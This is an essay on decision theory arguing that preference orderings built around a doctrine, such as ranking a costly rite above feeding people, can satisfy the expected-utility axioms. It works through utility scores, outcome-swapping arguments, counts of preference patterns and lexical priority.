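# Coherent dogmatism and the limits of consistency requirements on preferences

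## What do consistency requirements ask of preferences, and why hope they remove dogma?

Coherent dogmatism means putting one doctrine above nearly everything else while holding preferences that don't contradict each other. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how a person's beliefs, desires and choices ought to fit together. Decision theorists have a short list of rules for preferences, called coherence requirements, and many of them regard anyone who breaks these rules as to that extent irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents this as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. Whether a dogmatist can satisfy such an account matters for proposals that start from what people would want if they knew more and thought better, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004).

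### Outcomes, lotteries and orderings

Imagine a community whose doctrine demands a costly rite. The rite uses up grain, so in a bad year the community may have to choose between the rite and food, while in a good year it can have both. There are four outcomes:

- KF: rite kept, people fed
- KH: rite kept, people hungry
- DF: rite dropped, people fed
- DH: rite dropped, people hungry

An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, in every respect that matters to the person choosing. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines a "final outcome" in the same way. If a member of the community also cared who led the rite, we would need more than four outcomes.

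People can rarely choose an outcome directly. They can decide how much grain to store, for example, but the outcome also depends on the weather. They therefore choose between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. For example, 0.7 KH + 0.3 DH is a lottery with a 70% chance of KH and a 30% chance of DH. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk*, a set of lecture notes from 2015, the person choosing knows all the probabilities and can work out the overall odds when one lottery has another as its prize.

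A preference ordering ranks outcomes, or lotteries over them, from better to worse in one person's judgment. p ≽ q means that the person finds p at least as good as q, p ≻ q that she finds it strictly better, and p ∼ q that she finds the two equally good. A devout member of the community might have the ranking KF ≻ KH ≻ DF ≻ DH. She would like people to eat, but her ordering is doctrine-first because she ranks both outcomes with the rite above both without it.

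### The four requirements

Completeness requires that a person can compare any two lotteries: for all p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p, or both. So the believer must prefer KH (hunger with the rite) to DF (food without it), prefer DF to KH, or find them equally good. Many philosophers doubt that rationality demands this much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, where it is far from obvious that a sensible person must rank the outcomes. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could fill any gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules.

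Transitivity requires that if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r. If the believer ranks KF at least as high as KH, and KH at least as high as DF, she must rank KF at least as high as DF. Someone whose preferences form a cycle can end up paying for a series of trades that leaves her with what she had at the start. This is the objection behind the money-pump arguments that Gustafsson's title refers to.

Independence concerns what happens when two lotteries share a part. For any p, q and r, and any probability a greater than 0 and no greater than 1:

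ap + (1 − a)r ≽ aq + (1 − a)r if and only if p ≽ q.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a flood that will ruin both the temple and the granary, resulting in DH whatever the community decides. Otherwise, the community's choice between KH and DF determines the outcome. If the believer prefers KH to DF, she must also prefer 0.7 KH + 0.3 DH to 0.7 DF + 0.3 DH. Conversely, if she prefers the first gamble to the second, she must prefer KH to DF. The flood has the same probability and result in both gambles, so it should not affect her preference between them.

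In practice, people do not always ignore what two options have in common. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953, and one version of it uses a hundred numbered tickets. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble that pays $2,400 on 66 of the tickets, $2,500 on 33 and nothing on the last. If we remove the $2,400 on those 66 tickets from both options, many people switch to the gamble, although both options have lost the same thing. Some philosophers conclude that these people have made a mistake, others that independence is too strict a requirement.

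Continuity is the requirement that will give a devout person most trouble. If p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are probabilities a and b, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

ap + (1 − a)r ≻ q ≻ bp + (1 − b)r.

Continuity requires that a gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes be preferred to the middle one if the chance of the best is high enough, but not if it is low enough. For a believer who ranks KF ≻ KH ≻ DF, this implies that there is some probability of KF short of certainty, perhaps 0.999999, at which she would give up a guaranteed KH for a gamble between KF and DF. She would then be accepting a one-in-a-million risk that the rite lapses in order to get food. Many people feel that some things should never be gambled in this way. Many say they would not accept any chance of death for $10, but the same people would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. Gustafsson thinks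 money-pump arguments succeed for the other three requirements, but for continuity finds only something close to a money-pump argument.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery p is the average of those numbers weighted by probability, U(p) = Σ p(c)u(c), where the sum runs over the outcomes c. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern connected expected utility with the requirements. For a finite set of outcomes, a person's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a utility function u such that she finds any lottery p at least as good as any lottery q exactly when U(p) ≥ U(q).

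The harder half of the proof derives utilities from the requirements. It assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, which for the believer are KF and DH. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a mixture of KF and DH that she finds exactly as good, and the probability of KF in that mixture becomes the outcome's utility. If she is indifferent between KH for certain and a 0.9 chance of KF with a 0.1 chance of DH, then u(KH) = 0.9. Independence then lets her replace every outcome inside a lottery with its matching mixture. Any lottery therefore reduces to a single probability of getting KF rather than DH, and that probability is its expected utility.

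Conversely, if someone assigns any four numbers to the four outcomes and ranks lotteries by expected value, the ranking meets all four requirements. Any two expected values can be compared, and the comparisons never form a cycle, so completeness and transitivity hold. Mixing the same r in the same proportion into two lotteries cannot reverse the order of their expected values, so independence holds. Small changes in probability make only small changes in expected value, so continuity holds. A utility function that fits a set of preferences is therefore enough to show that they meet all four requirements. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that a person who violates even one of the four has no such function.

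If u represents a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The believer's 0.9 could therefore be 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. The number also doesn't measure pleasure or zeal. Daniel Hausman's *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* treats utility as only an indicator of where something stands in a person's ranking, not as a further good that she seeks.

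The theorem does not limit which outcomes can have high utilities. Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, writes that expected utility theory does not prescribe the specific content of a person's ends and only rules out certain combinations of preferences. Hausman gives the example of Peter, who would rather have a side serving of mouse droppings than carrots. The theory allows this preference unless Peter also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy.

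### Wanting the rite, and wanting what it brings

Peter's trouble depends on his belief that mouse droppings are bad for him. Many preferences depend on beliefs in this way. A preference is instrumental when someone wants a thing as a means, and terminal when they want it for its own sake. A preference for the rite could be either. One member of the community may keep it because he thinks it brings rain, and rain brings food, while another may want it kept whatever it brings.

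We can tell these two people apart by comparing outcomes that differ only in the rite. The man who wants rain has KF ∼ DF and KH ∼ DH, because once he knows whether people will eat, the rite adds nothing. He favors the rite only when choosing between lotteries, since he thinks a year with it has better odds of food than a year without it. The devout member has KF ≻ DF. The outcomes already include everything she cares about, so no hidden benefit can explain this preference, and the rite must matter to her in itself.

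### What makes a commitment dogmatic

A person is dogmatically committed to a doctrine when she ranks it above nearly everything else and does not give it up in response to argument or evidence.

Recent philosophical work on fanaticism also separates how highly a person ranks a doctrine from whether she is open to revising it. Paul Katsafanas, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, argues that a fanatic has at least one sacred value. She thinks it wrong to sacrifice that value for any quantity of an ordinary one, and wrong even to contemplate most such trades. This is stricter than ranking the doctrine above *nearly* everything. She also keeps her commitment "dialectically invulnerable", which means that no argument, distinction or counterexample would dislodge it. She may still argue at great length, but her commitment does not depend on the outcome. Anders Breivik, who murdered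 77 people in Norway in 2011, sent out a manifesto of some 1,500 pages.

Dogmatic commitment is a wider category than fanaticism. Katsafanas finds sacred values throughout ordinary religious, political and personal life, and he reserves the word "fanatic" for people who also have a fragile sense of self, feel threatened when others do not share the value, and identify with a group defined by it. He counts the abolitionist John Brown, who killed in the cause of ending slavery, as a fanatic with a just cause, whereas Quassim Cassam holds that fanatics always pursue perverted ideals. Like Katsafanas's account of fanaticism, the two-part definition of dogmatic commitment describes how a person holds a doctrine and leaves open whether the doctrine is any good.

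A preference ordering at one moment can reveal only the first part. Suppose two members of the community both rank the outcomes KF ≻ KH ≻ DF ≻ DH and agree about every lottery, so they have the same utility function. One of them would change her mind if a friend gave her a good argument against the rite, but nothing would change the other's mind. They differ in what they would prefer after hearing the argument. The four requirements do not cover this, because they only relate preferences that a person holds at the same time. Hausman notes that it is not irrational to change one's preferences. The axioms also do not require anyone to change them.

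### The hope, and Hume's reply

The idea that better reasoning would cure dogma has a long history. In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, Katsafanas traces it to Locke, Kant and other Enlightenment philosophers, who explained fanaticism as a defect of reason. They held that the fanatic is unwavering in his ideal, refuses to submit it to rational criticism, and claims some warrant for it beyond reason, typically a revelation.

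The most persuasive reason to hope that consistency requirements remove dogma is that people usually hold a doctrine because of factual beliefs, such as that the rite brings rain or that the founder spoke with a god, and seldom as a mere taste. Many such beliefs would not survive the standards that the same people apply when they buy a horse or judge a rumour. On this argument, if a person had to justify her wants by consistent reasoning, with no exemption for the doctrine, she would lose those beliefs and the wants that rest on them.

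The last step has unexpected support from David Hume, in *Of liberty and necessity* and the sections that follow it in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume observes that a man may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but the longing stops once he is convinced of his mistake. When someone wills an action only as a means, the willing is "secondary", and he becomes indifferent to the action as soon as he finds that it does not produce the result. The member who keeps the rite for the rain is in the same position. If he learns that the rite has no effect on the weather, he has no reason left to spend grain on it.

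But he changes his mind because he learns the truth. Before that, he could satisfy all four requirements with a false belief about rain and choices that made sense given that belief. For consistency to remove the doctrine, there must also be a requirement about evidence, and a dogmatist can be quite skilful at meeting such requirements. Charles Freeman, a Massachusetts farmer whose case a medical journal reported in 1880, killed his daughter because he believed God had commanded it, and promised his neighbours that she would rise on the third day. When she did not, he answered that "day" had its scriptural sense and that he did not know its length. Katsafanas points out how local the failure is. Freeman reasoned calmly, even cleverly, about everything except the one point he would not give up.

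The member who wants the rite for its own sake is a harder case still, since there may be no false belief to correct. If there is none, Hume would not call the desire unreasonable. He says it is not "contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, because a passion does not represent anything. A belief can be false because it purports to copy how things are, but anger or thirst copies nothing and so cannot conflict with the truth. For Hume, we can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on the supposed existence of something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, strictly speaking, the fault lies in the judgment.

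John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme from moderate Humeans. An extreme Humean claims only that no preference can be irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about each preference taken singly but holds that some patterns of preference are irrational. For her, preferences about means must fit preferences about ends, and preferences must be consistent with one another in the ways that the axioms of decision theory set out. On the moderate view, a critic can fault the devout member for choosing a botched ceremony when she knows how to perform a proper one, or for ranking her outcomes in a circle, but not for caring about the rite more than about food.

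Not everyone accepts even the moderate view. Derek Parfit imagined a person indifferent to anything that happens to him on a future Tuesday, and many readers find that attitude irrational even if it is consistent with everything else he wants. Anyone who says so has gone beyond consistency and made a judgment about what is worth wanting. Requiring a justification for every want would exclude too much, though a defender of the hope might prefer it as a way to stay within reasoning. Someone who wants people to have enough to eat, for its own sake, has no further end to cite in defence of that want, so a rule that excluded the rite for lacking a justification would exclude this want too.

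## Can an ordering built around a doctrine satisfy every axiom?

An ordering built around a doctrine can satisfy all four axioms, and four numbers are enough to prove it. Take the devout member of the community, who wants the rite for its own sake and would also like people to eat. Give each outcome 100 units if the community keeps the rite and 1 unit if people have food:

- KF: 100 + 1 = 101
- KH: 100 + 0 = 100
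- DF: 0 + 1 = 1
- DH: 0 + 0 = 0

Both outcomes with the rite score higher than both outcomes without it, so the ordering is doctrine-first. To extend it to lotteries, let her rank them by expected utility. Each score is a part for the rite plus a part for food, so the expected utility of any lottery p comes to

U(p) = 100 × (probability of the rite) + (probability of food).

One percentage point of probability for the rite is therefore worth as much to her as the difference between certain hunger and certain food. Suppose one plan gives an even chance of the rite but leaves everyone hungry (0.5 KH + 0.5 DH), while another feeds everyone but gives the rite a 49% chance (0.49 KF + 0.51 DF). Both plans have an expected value of 50, so she is indifferent. If feeding everyone cut the chance of the rite to 48%, she would choose the plan that leaves them hungry.

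If she also kept the same four numbers for life, whatever arguments and evidence she met, she would be dogmatic in both ways the definition requires without violating any axiom.

### Checking the axioms

The proof rests on one fact about expected utility. When we mix two lotteries, we mix the probabilities of every outcome in the same proportion, so the expected utilities mix in that proportion too:

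U(ap + (1 − a)r) = aU(p) + (1 − a)U(r).

Completeness and transitivity follow at once, since expected utilities are real numbers, which we can always compare and which never form a cycle.

For independence, take two mixtures that share the part r and subtract one expected utility from the other. The r terms cancel:

U(ap + (1 − a)r) − U(aq + (1 − a)r) = a(U(p) − U(q)).

Since a is positive, both sides have the same sign, and the believer ranks the two mixtures as she ranks p and q. In the flood case, KH and DF are 99 units apart. A 30% chance of disaster shrinks the gap between the gambles to 0.7 × 99 = 69.3 units but cannot reverse it.

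For continuity, suppose that p ≻ q ≻ r, and let

t = (U(q) − U(r)) / (U(p) − U(r)).

U(q) lies strictly between U(r) and U(p), so t lies strictly between 0 and 1. The mixture ap + (1 − a)r is better than q when a is greater than t, and worse than q when a is less than t. We can therefore satisfy continuity by choosing any a between t and 1 and any b between 0 and t, which completes the proof.

The number t is the believer's breaking point. For KF, KH and DF it is (100 − 1)/(101 − 1) = 0.99. She will exchange a guaranteed rite in a hungry year for a gamble that guarantees food and gives the rite a better than 99% chance. For KH, DF and DH the breaking point is 1/100. Here she will exchange guaranteed food for a slightly better than 1% chance of the rite, even though the gamble leaves her hungry whether or not the rite takes place. Most people would find this appalling, but continuity only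 requires a breaking point strictly between 0 and 1, so 0.01 satisfies it.

### Any weight, and any ranking

The proof works with any number W greater than 1 in place of 100. If the rite is worth W units, the four outcomes score W + 1, W, 1 and 0, and the ordering is still doctrine-first. The breaking point between KH and a gamble on KF and DF becomes 1 − 1/W. A mild believer with W = 2 would take the gamble if the chance of KF were better than even. With W = 1,000,000 the breaking point is 0.999999, and with W at a billion she would risk the rite for food only if the chance of losing it were smaller than one in a billion.

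Someone who accepts such a gamble at some odds can still be a dogmatist. To meet the definition, she need only rank the doctrine above *nearly* everything, and W can be large enough that her willingness to trade never shows in practice. But no finite W can represent the preferences of a believer who refuses the gamble at all odds short of certainty, and those preferences violate continuity.

The same proof works for other scores. Someone who scores the outcomes 0, 1, 100 and 101, in the same order, most wants the rite dropped and the people hungry. Someone who scores them all 0 is indifferent among them. Both satisfy the four axioms. The scores also need not be a sum of separate parts. A believer who thinks a feast makes the rite far holier might give KF 150 instead of 101, and the proof would still hold, since it uses only the fact that expected utilities are weighted averages.

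We can also go from a ranking to numbers. According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a utility function can represent a ranking of finitely many options exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. One way to find the numbers is to count, for each outcome, the outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. For the believer this gives KF 4, KH 3, DF 2 and DH 1. The method works because of transitivity. If x is at least as good as y, then x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's count cannot be lower. If x is strictly better, x's count is higher because it includes x and y's count does not.

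Once the outcomes have numbers, we can treat those numbers as utilities and rank lotteries by expected utility. So every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes, however strange, extends to preferences over lotteries that satisfy all four axioms.

A ranking of outcomes can be extended to gambles in many ways, however, because it settles very little about them. With the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1, the breaking point between KH and the gamble on KF and DF is only (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5, although the believer's ranking of the four outcomes has not changed. When numbers express only a ranking, we can replace them with any others in the same order. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives the example of Alice, who prefers Mexican food to Japanese food. Utilities of 10 and 5 express this, and so do 100 and −25. Only preferences over lotteries give meaning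 to the gaps between the numbers. Two believers can therefore rank every outcome the same way and still differ enormously in how much hunger they would risk for the rite, without either being inconsistent.

These arguments don't depend on the outcomes being about rites or food. This is easy to see in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, where Li (2025) states and proves von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Anyone writing a proof in Lean has to state every assumption. Li's definition of a lottery uses an unspecified type X for the set of outcomes and requires only that X be finite. Elsewhere Li assumes that the set has at least one member and that we can tell whether two outcomes are the same. Li's examples of outcomes are a car, cash and a vacation, but the definitions apply equally to a famine, a rite and a massacre.

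### Exchanging two outcomes

Since the axioms treat outcomes as bare labels, we can swap KH (hunger with the rite) and DF (food without it) in the believer's ordering. The other two outcomes stay where they are.

| Outcome | Believer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| KF: rite kept, people fed | 101 | 101 |
| KH: rite kept, people hungry | 100 | 1 |
| DF: rite dropped, people fed | 1 | 100 |
| DH: rite dropped, people hungry | 0 | 0 |

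The scores on the right belong to a humanitarian, who assigns 100 units to food and 1 to the rite. She would like the community to keep its rite, but she wants above all that people eat. She is as uncompromising as the believer. If the community were certain to have food but not the rite, she would give up that certainty to keep the rite only if the chance of food stayed above 99%.

The exchange preserves the axioms whether or not we use utilities. For any lottery p, let p\* be the lottery in which KH and DF have traded probabilities. Define a new ordering by the rule that p is at least as good as q in the new ordering exactly when p\* is at least as good as q\* in the old one. Exchanging the labels in a mixture gives the same result as exchanging them in each part and then mixing:

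(ap + (1 − a)r)\* = ap\* + (1 − a)r\*.

Each instance of an axiom for the new ordering is thus an instance of the same axiom for the old ordering, with p\*, q\* and r\* in place of p, q and r. So if the old ordering satisfies an axiom, the new one does too. The converse also holds, because swapping KH and DF twice restores the original.

Suppose a critic offers three lotteries as proof that the believer violates independence. Swapping KH and DF throughout those lotteries would give an equally good proof against the humanitarian. A test that uses only the axioms must therefore pass both of them or fail both of them. A test that instead counted the cycles in a person's preferences, or the number of times she violated independence, would give both the same count.

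The argument doesn't require all four axioms. Someone who rejects completeness, or who thinks Allais's subjects were right to violate independence, can drop that axiom and run the exchange on the rest. They can also add axioms, as long as those treat outcomes as labels too.

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* contains a less dramatic example of swapping outcomes in a ranking. Sarah and Steven each choose whether to split or steal $100,000. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that person gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A selfish Sarah most wants the whole sum, then the even split, and is indifferent between the two outcomes that leave her with nothing. If we swap her top two outcomes, she becomes fair-minded and likes the even split best. (The textbook's fair-minded Sarah is also kind, and would rather Steven had the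 money than nobody.) All three rankings are complete and transitive, and the textbook concludes that we cannot know which choice is rational for Sarah until we know her preferences.

The exchange shows only that the two orderings have the same structure. The matching scores in the table do not mean that the believer cares about the rite as intensely as the humanitarian cares about food. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two people can rank all the options, and lotteries over them, the same way even if one finds every option merely tolerable and the other finds some wonderful and others agonizing.

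### The same beliefs about the harvest

The believer's trouble might lie in her beliefs, and the exchange might hide this because its lotteries come with probabilities attached. In practice nobody tells the community the odds of a good harvest. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory doesn't require the odds to be given. In it, an option assigns an outcome to each state of the world, such as a good harvest or a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his axioms and his theorem that if a person's preferences among such options satisfy the axioms, those preferences determine both her utilities and the probabilities she gives to the states.

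Savage's axioms do not refer to the content of outcomes either, so we can again exchange KH and DF wherever they occur without changing the states of the world. The believer and the humanitarian then have the same beliefs about the weather. Suppose both think that a good harvest has a 60% chance. Keeping the rite leads to KF after a good harvest and KH after a bad one, while dropping it leads to DF either way. For the believer, keeping the rite is worth 0.6 × 101 + 0.4 × 100 = 100.6, and dropping it is worth 1. For the humanitarian, keeping it is worth 0.6 × 101 + 0.4 × 1 = 61, and dropping it is worth 100. The believer therefore keeps the rite and the humanitarian drops it, even though they agree about the facts.

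This believer knows the odds of hunger as well as the humanitarian does and accepts them, so she makes no mistake that anyone could correct, unlike the man who performs the rite to bring rain.

### A borrowed idea from logic

Logicians use exchanges of this kind to decide which words belong to logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* describes the test as checking whether switching some objects with others makes any difference to a word. Switching A with C among the first five letters of the alphabet makes a difference to "is a vowel", which applies to A but not to C, but makes no difference to "is a letter". The logician Alfred Tarski suggested that the logical notions are exactly those that no exchange of objects affects.

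"Upholds the doctrine" is like "is a vowel" because it applies to KH but not to DF. Transitivity is more like "is a letter", since relabeling the outcomes doesn't affect whether it holds. If three outcomes form a cycle, they still form one after we relabel them.

This independence from content is useful when people disagree. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he has good reason to hold, and someone with no politics may have no opinion. All of them can agree that the combination is irrational, because judging coherence requires no view about taxation. For the same reason, judging Ravi incoherent would not give an observer a view about taxation. Likewise, the coherence of the believer and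 the humanitarian does not show whether the rite matters more than food.

### Counting the patterns

We can also measure how strict a consistency requirement is by counting what it rules out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) begins with someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to get a slice with mushrooms, and pays a penny for pineapple instead. He then accepts free swaps from pineapple to onions and from onions to mushrooms, and ends up with the slice he started with, a penny poorer. Yudkowsky uses this to argue against circular preferences, but he concedes that the argument does not show which topping is best, and that there are "at least six possible consistent orderings", any of which would have avoided the loss.

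Three toppings make three pairs. Without ties, each pair can go either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of preference. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, and the other six are the orderings that Yudkowsky allows. He adds in a footnote that more orderings are possible if a person can be indifferent between toppings. Each topping comes first in two of the six, so removing the cycles doesn't favor any topping.

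The community's four outcomes make six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of strict preference. Only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of these are transitive, meaning that they rank the outcomes in a line from best to worst. Each of the other 40 contains a cycle of three, such as KF ≻ KH ≻ DF ≻ KF. Transitivity is therefore a demanding requirement, since it rules out almost two thirds of the patterns.

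Yet requiring transitivity does not affect how often KH beats DF, the preference that divides the believer from the humanitarian. KH beats DF in half of all the patterns, 32 of 64, because fixing that one preference leaves the other five pairs free. It also beats DF in half of the transitive patterns, 12 of 24, because swapping the two labels pairs each ordering that has KH above DF with one that has DF above KH.

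| | All patterns | Transitive patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 64 | 24 |
| KH ≻ DF | 32 | 12 |
| DF ≻ KH | 32 | 12 |
| Both outcomes with the rite above both without | 4 | 4 |
| Both outcomes with food above both without | 4 | 4 |

All full doctrine-first patterns are transitive. Such a pattern ranks each outcome with the rite above each outcome without it, which fixes four of the six pairs and leaves two free, so 4 of the 64 patterns are of this kind. A cycle would have to pass from an outcome with the rite to one without it and back again, but no outcome without the rite beats one with it. Doctrine-first patterns therefore make up one in six of the transitive patterns, compared with one in sixteen of all patterns. This does not show that consistency favours doctrine, because the exchange guarantees the same gain to patterns that put food first. Any preference that divides the outcomes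 cleanly into a better pair and a worse pair avoids cycles for the same reason, whatever the division is about.

The split is still even if ties are allowed. Four outcomes then have 75 complete and transitive rankings. KH is above DF in 31 of them, DF is above KH in 31, and the two are tied in 13.

The count gives every pattern equal weight, but a real population would not be spread so evenly. Suppose a town has 100 believers, 40 of whom have a cycle somewhere in their preferences, and 100 humanitarians, 10 of whom do. A test for transitivity would pass 60 believers and 90 humanitarians. The believers' share would fall only because more of them had cycles, not because they preferred KH to DF. Any of the 40 could repair her cycle and still put the rite first. Finding out whether dogmatic people actually have more cycles requires evidence about people, not an exchange of labels.

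### Agreement between defenders and critics

Yudkowsky applies his concession to human lives as well as to matters of taste like pizza toppings. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he imagines Robert, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget, who might value the life of a 10-year-old at five times that of a 70-year-old. If Robert's spending does not fit any consistent rate of exchange between the two, he could rearrange it to save more people in one group without losing any in the other. This gives him a reason to have some rate, but no reason to choose five over one or a hundred. Yudkowsky writes that the coherence theorem does not settle which things to value more than others, or by how much.

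Yudkowsky argues for expected utility theory, so he has no motive to understate what it can do. Critics of the theory agree with him on this point. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that rational agents need not satisfy the axioms, and they particularly doubt that rationality requires completeness. They also hold that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are normatively acceptable. They call it a theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns the choice of means to one's ends, as opposed to value rationality, which concerns the ends themselves. They write that it offers no guidance on how to value human and animal lives, or on when a democracy may give up equality for efficiency.

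Tan and colleagues add that we can infer little about what an agent will do from its coherence alone, since we can describe even an agent that does nothing as maximising some utility function. For the person who scores all four outcomes 0, every option has the same expected utility, so doing nothing is always among her best choices. She satisfies the axioms, as do the believer, the humanitarian and the person who wants everyone to go hungry.

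### When an exchange makes a difference

The exchange argument covers a requirement only if the requirement treats outcomes as interchangeable labels. If a requirement refers to features of outcomes, such as whom they affect, when things happen or how much of something there is, an ordering can satisfy it even though the ordering produced by the exchange violates it.

Suppose we replace "people fed" with two possibilities, one meal a day and two meals a day, and require that more food never be worse when everything else is equal. A believer who ranks two meals above one when the rite is kept satisfies this requirement. If we swap these two outcomes in the believer's ordering, it ranks one meal above two and violates the requirement. The swapped ordering is still transitive and still satisfies the other three axioms. It fails only because the new requirement distinguishes one meal from two.

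Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested large language models against a requirement of this kind. They took 100 statements describing outcomes, wrote each in seven versions with steadily more of whatever made the outcome worth choosing, and asked models to choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. They define a coherent model as one that never becomes less likely to choose an outcome as its valued feature increases. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of the sets of comparisons between a statement's seven versions and one alternative with reasoning off, and in 58.6% with reasoning on. A model with a perfect score would fail if we exchanged the labels of the weakest and strongest versions, so the exchange argument does not apply to this test. Ajayi and colleagues still distinguish coherent values from reasonable ones, which fall within the range a pluralistic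 society can accept, and they think trust requires both.

Even requirements that people ordinarily call formal can fall outside the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on structural rationality, describes such requirements as ones we can apply while abstracting "at least somewhat" from the content of a person's attitudes. The rule against believing both a statement and its negation, for example, applies whatever the statement is about, but it depends on the logical relation between the two beliefs. Someone who believes both "it will rain" and "it will not rain" contradicts herself, but if we swap "it will not rain" with "the granary is full", she believes two things that can both be true. The four axioms avoid this problem because the only relation between outcomes they use is the person's own preferences.

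Logicians have met the same problem with their test for logical words. If they hold some structure fixed, such as the order of moments in time, and consider only exchanges that preserve it, they have to explain why that structure deserves special treatment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logical constants points out. Someone who adds a requirement about amounts of food to the four axioms likewise has to explain why food should count, because the axioms give no reason.

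A requirement can also refer to features without excluding the believer. She satisfies the rule that more food is never worse when all else is equal, since she ranks KF above KH and DF above DH. The humanitarian satisfies it too. They disagree about only one of the six pairs of outcomes, KH and DF, where the community can have more food only by giving up the rite. A requirement that accepts only one of their orderings must apply to that choice or to gambles that involve it.

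## What if the doctrine may never be traded for anything?

Every believer so far, even one who values the rite at a billion units, would risk it for food if the chance of losing it were small enough. A stricter believer would refuse however small the chance. For her the rite has lexical priority over food, which means she compares two options by the rite alone and considers food only to break a tie. The term comes from the way a dictionary orders words, by their first letter, then by their second if the first is the same, and so on.

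To apply this to lotteries, let R(p) be the probability that the community keeps the rite under lottery p, and F(p) the probability that people have food. The absolutist, as we can call her, ranks lotteries by this rule:

p ≽ q if and only if R(p) > R(q), or R(p) = R(q) and F(p) ≥ F(q).

She ranks the four outcomes KF ≻ KH ≻ DF ≻ DH, as the earlier believers do, and differs from them only in how she gambles.

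### Three axioms out of four

The absolutist's preferences are complete because she can compare any two lotteries by their chances of the rite and, if those are equal, by their chances of food. Her preferences are also transitive. Suppose that p ≽ q and q ≽ r. Then the chance of the rite cannot rise from p to q or from q to r. If it falls at either step, she strictly prefers p to r. If it stays the same at both, the chance of food cannot rise at either step, so p is at least as good as r.

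Independence holds because mixing r into two lotteries multiplies the difference between their chances of the rite by a, just as it did with expected utilities, and multiplies the difference between their chances of food by a too. The lottery with the higher chance of the rite therefore still has the higher chance after mixing. If the two chances were equal, they stay equal, and food breaks the tie the same way as before.

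Continuity fails for KF, KH and DF. The gamble aKF + (1 − a)DF guarantees food but keeps the rite only with probability a, while KH keeps it for certain, so the absolutist prefers KH for every a below 1. Continuity also fails for KH, DF and DH. It requires her to prefer DF to a gamble that gives KH with some small enough probability and DH otherwise. She prefers the gamble however small that probability is, because DF gives no chance of keeping the rite.

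### Why one number is not enough

If we describe the absolutist by giving the rite infinite utility, she must be indifferent between a 1% chance and a 99% chance of it, because both have infinite expected utility. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) illustrates the problem with a doctor who must choose among three drugs. All of them cure a fatal disease, but they carry a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million risk of a deadly reaction. If a death is infinitely bad, all three drugs are equally bad, although the doctor should obviously choose the third.

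No other assignment of real numbers can represent the absolutist's preferences. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued utility function represents a lexical ordering of all pairs of real numbers. His proof also works for the absolutist's lotteries, because they include every pair of probabilities between 0 and 1.

Suppose that some function gave each lottery a number, with higher numbers for better lotteries. For each probability x, there are two lotteries that both give the rite probability x, one in which people certainly go hungry and one in which they certainly eat. The second is better, so its number is higher, leaving a gap between the two. Gaps for different values of x cannot overlap, because a lottery with a higher chance of the rite is better whatever happens to the food. Every gap contains a fraction, so choosing one from each gap would match every real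 number between 0 and 1 with a different fraction. This is impossible, because we can put all the fractions in an endless list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include all the real numbers between 0 and 1.

The four outcomes on their own still have a utility function, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1. Only lotteries cause difficulty, because there are so many of them.

The mathematician Melvin Hausner found a substitute, also in 1954, which was to replace the single utility with an ordered list of utilities. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, state the result for a finite set of outcomes. A person's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there is a list of utility functions such that she ranks lotteries by the expected value of the first, breaks ties with the second, breaks any remaining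 ties with the third, and so on. The absolutist needs a list of two, with the rite first and food second:

- KF: (1, 1)
- KH: (1, 0)
- DF: (0, 1)
- DH: (0, 0)

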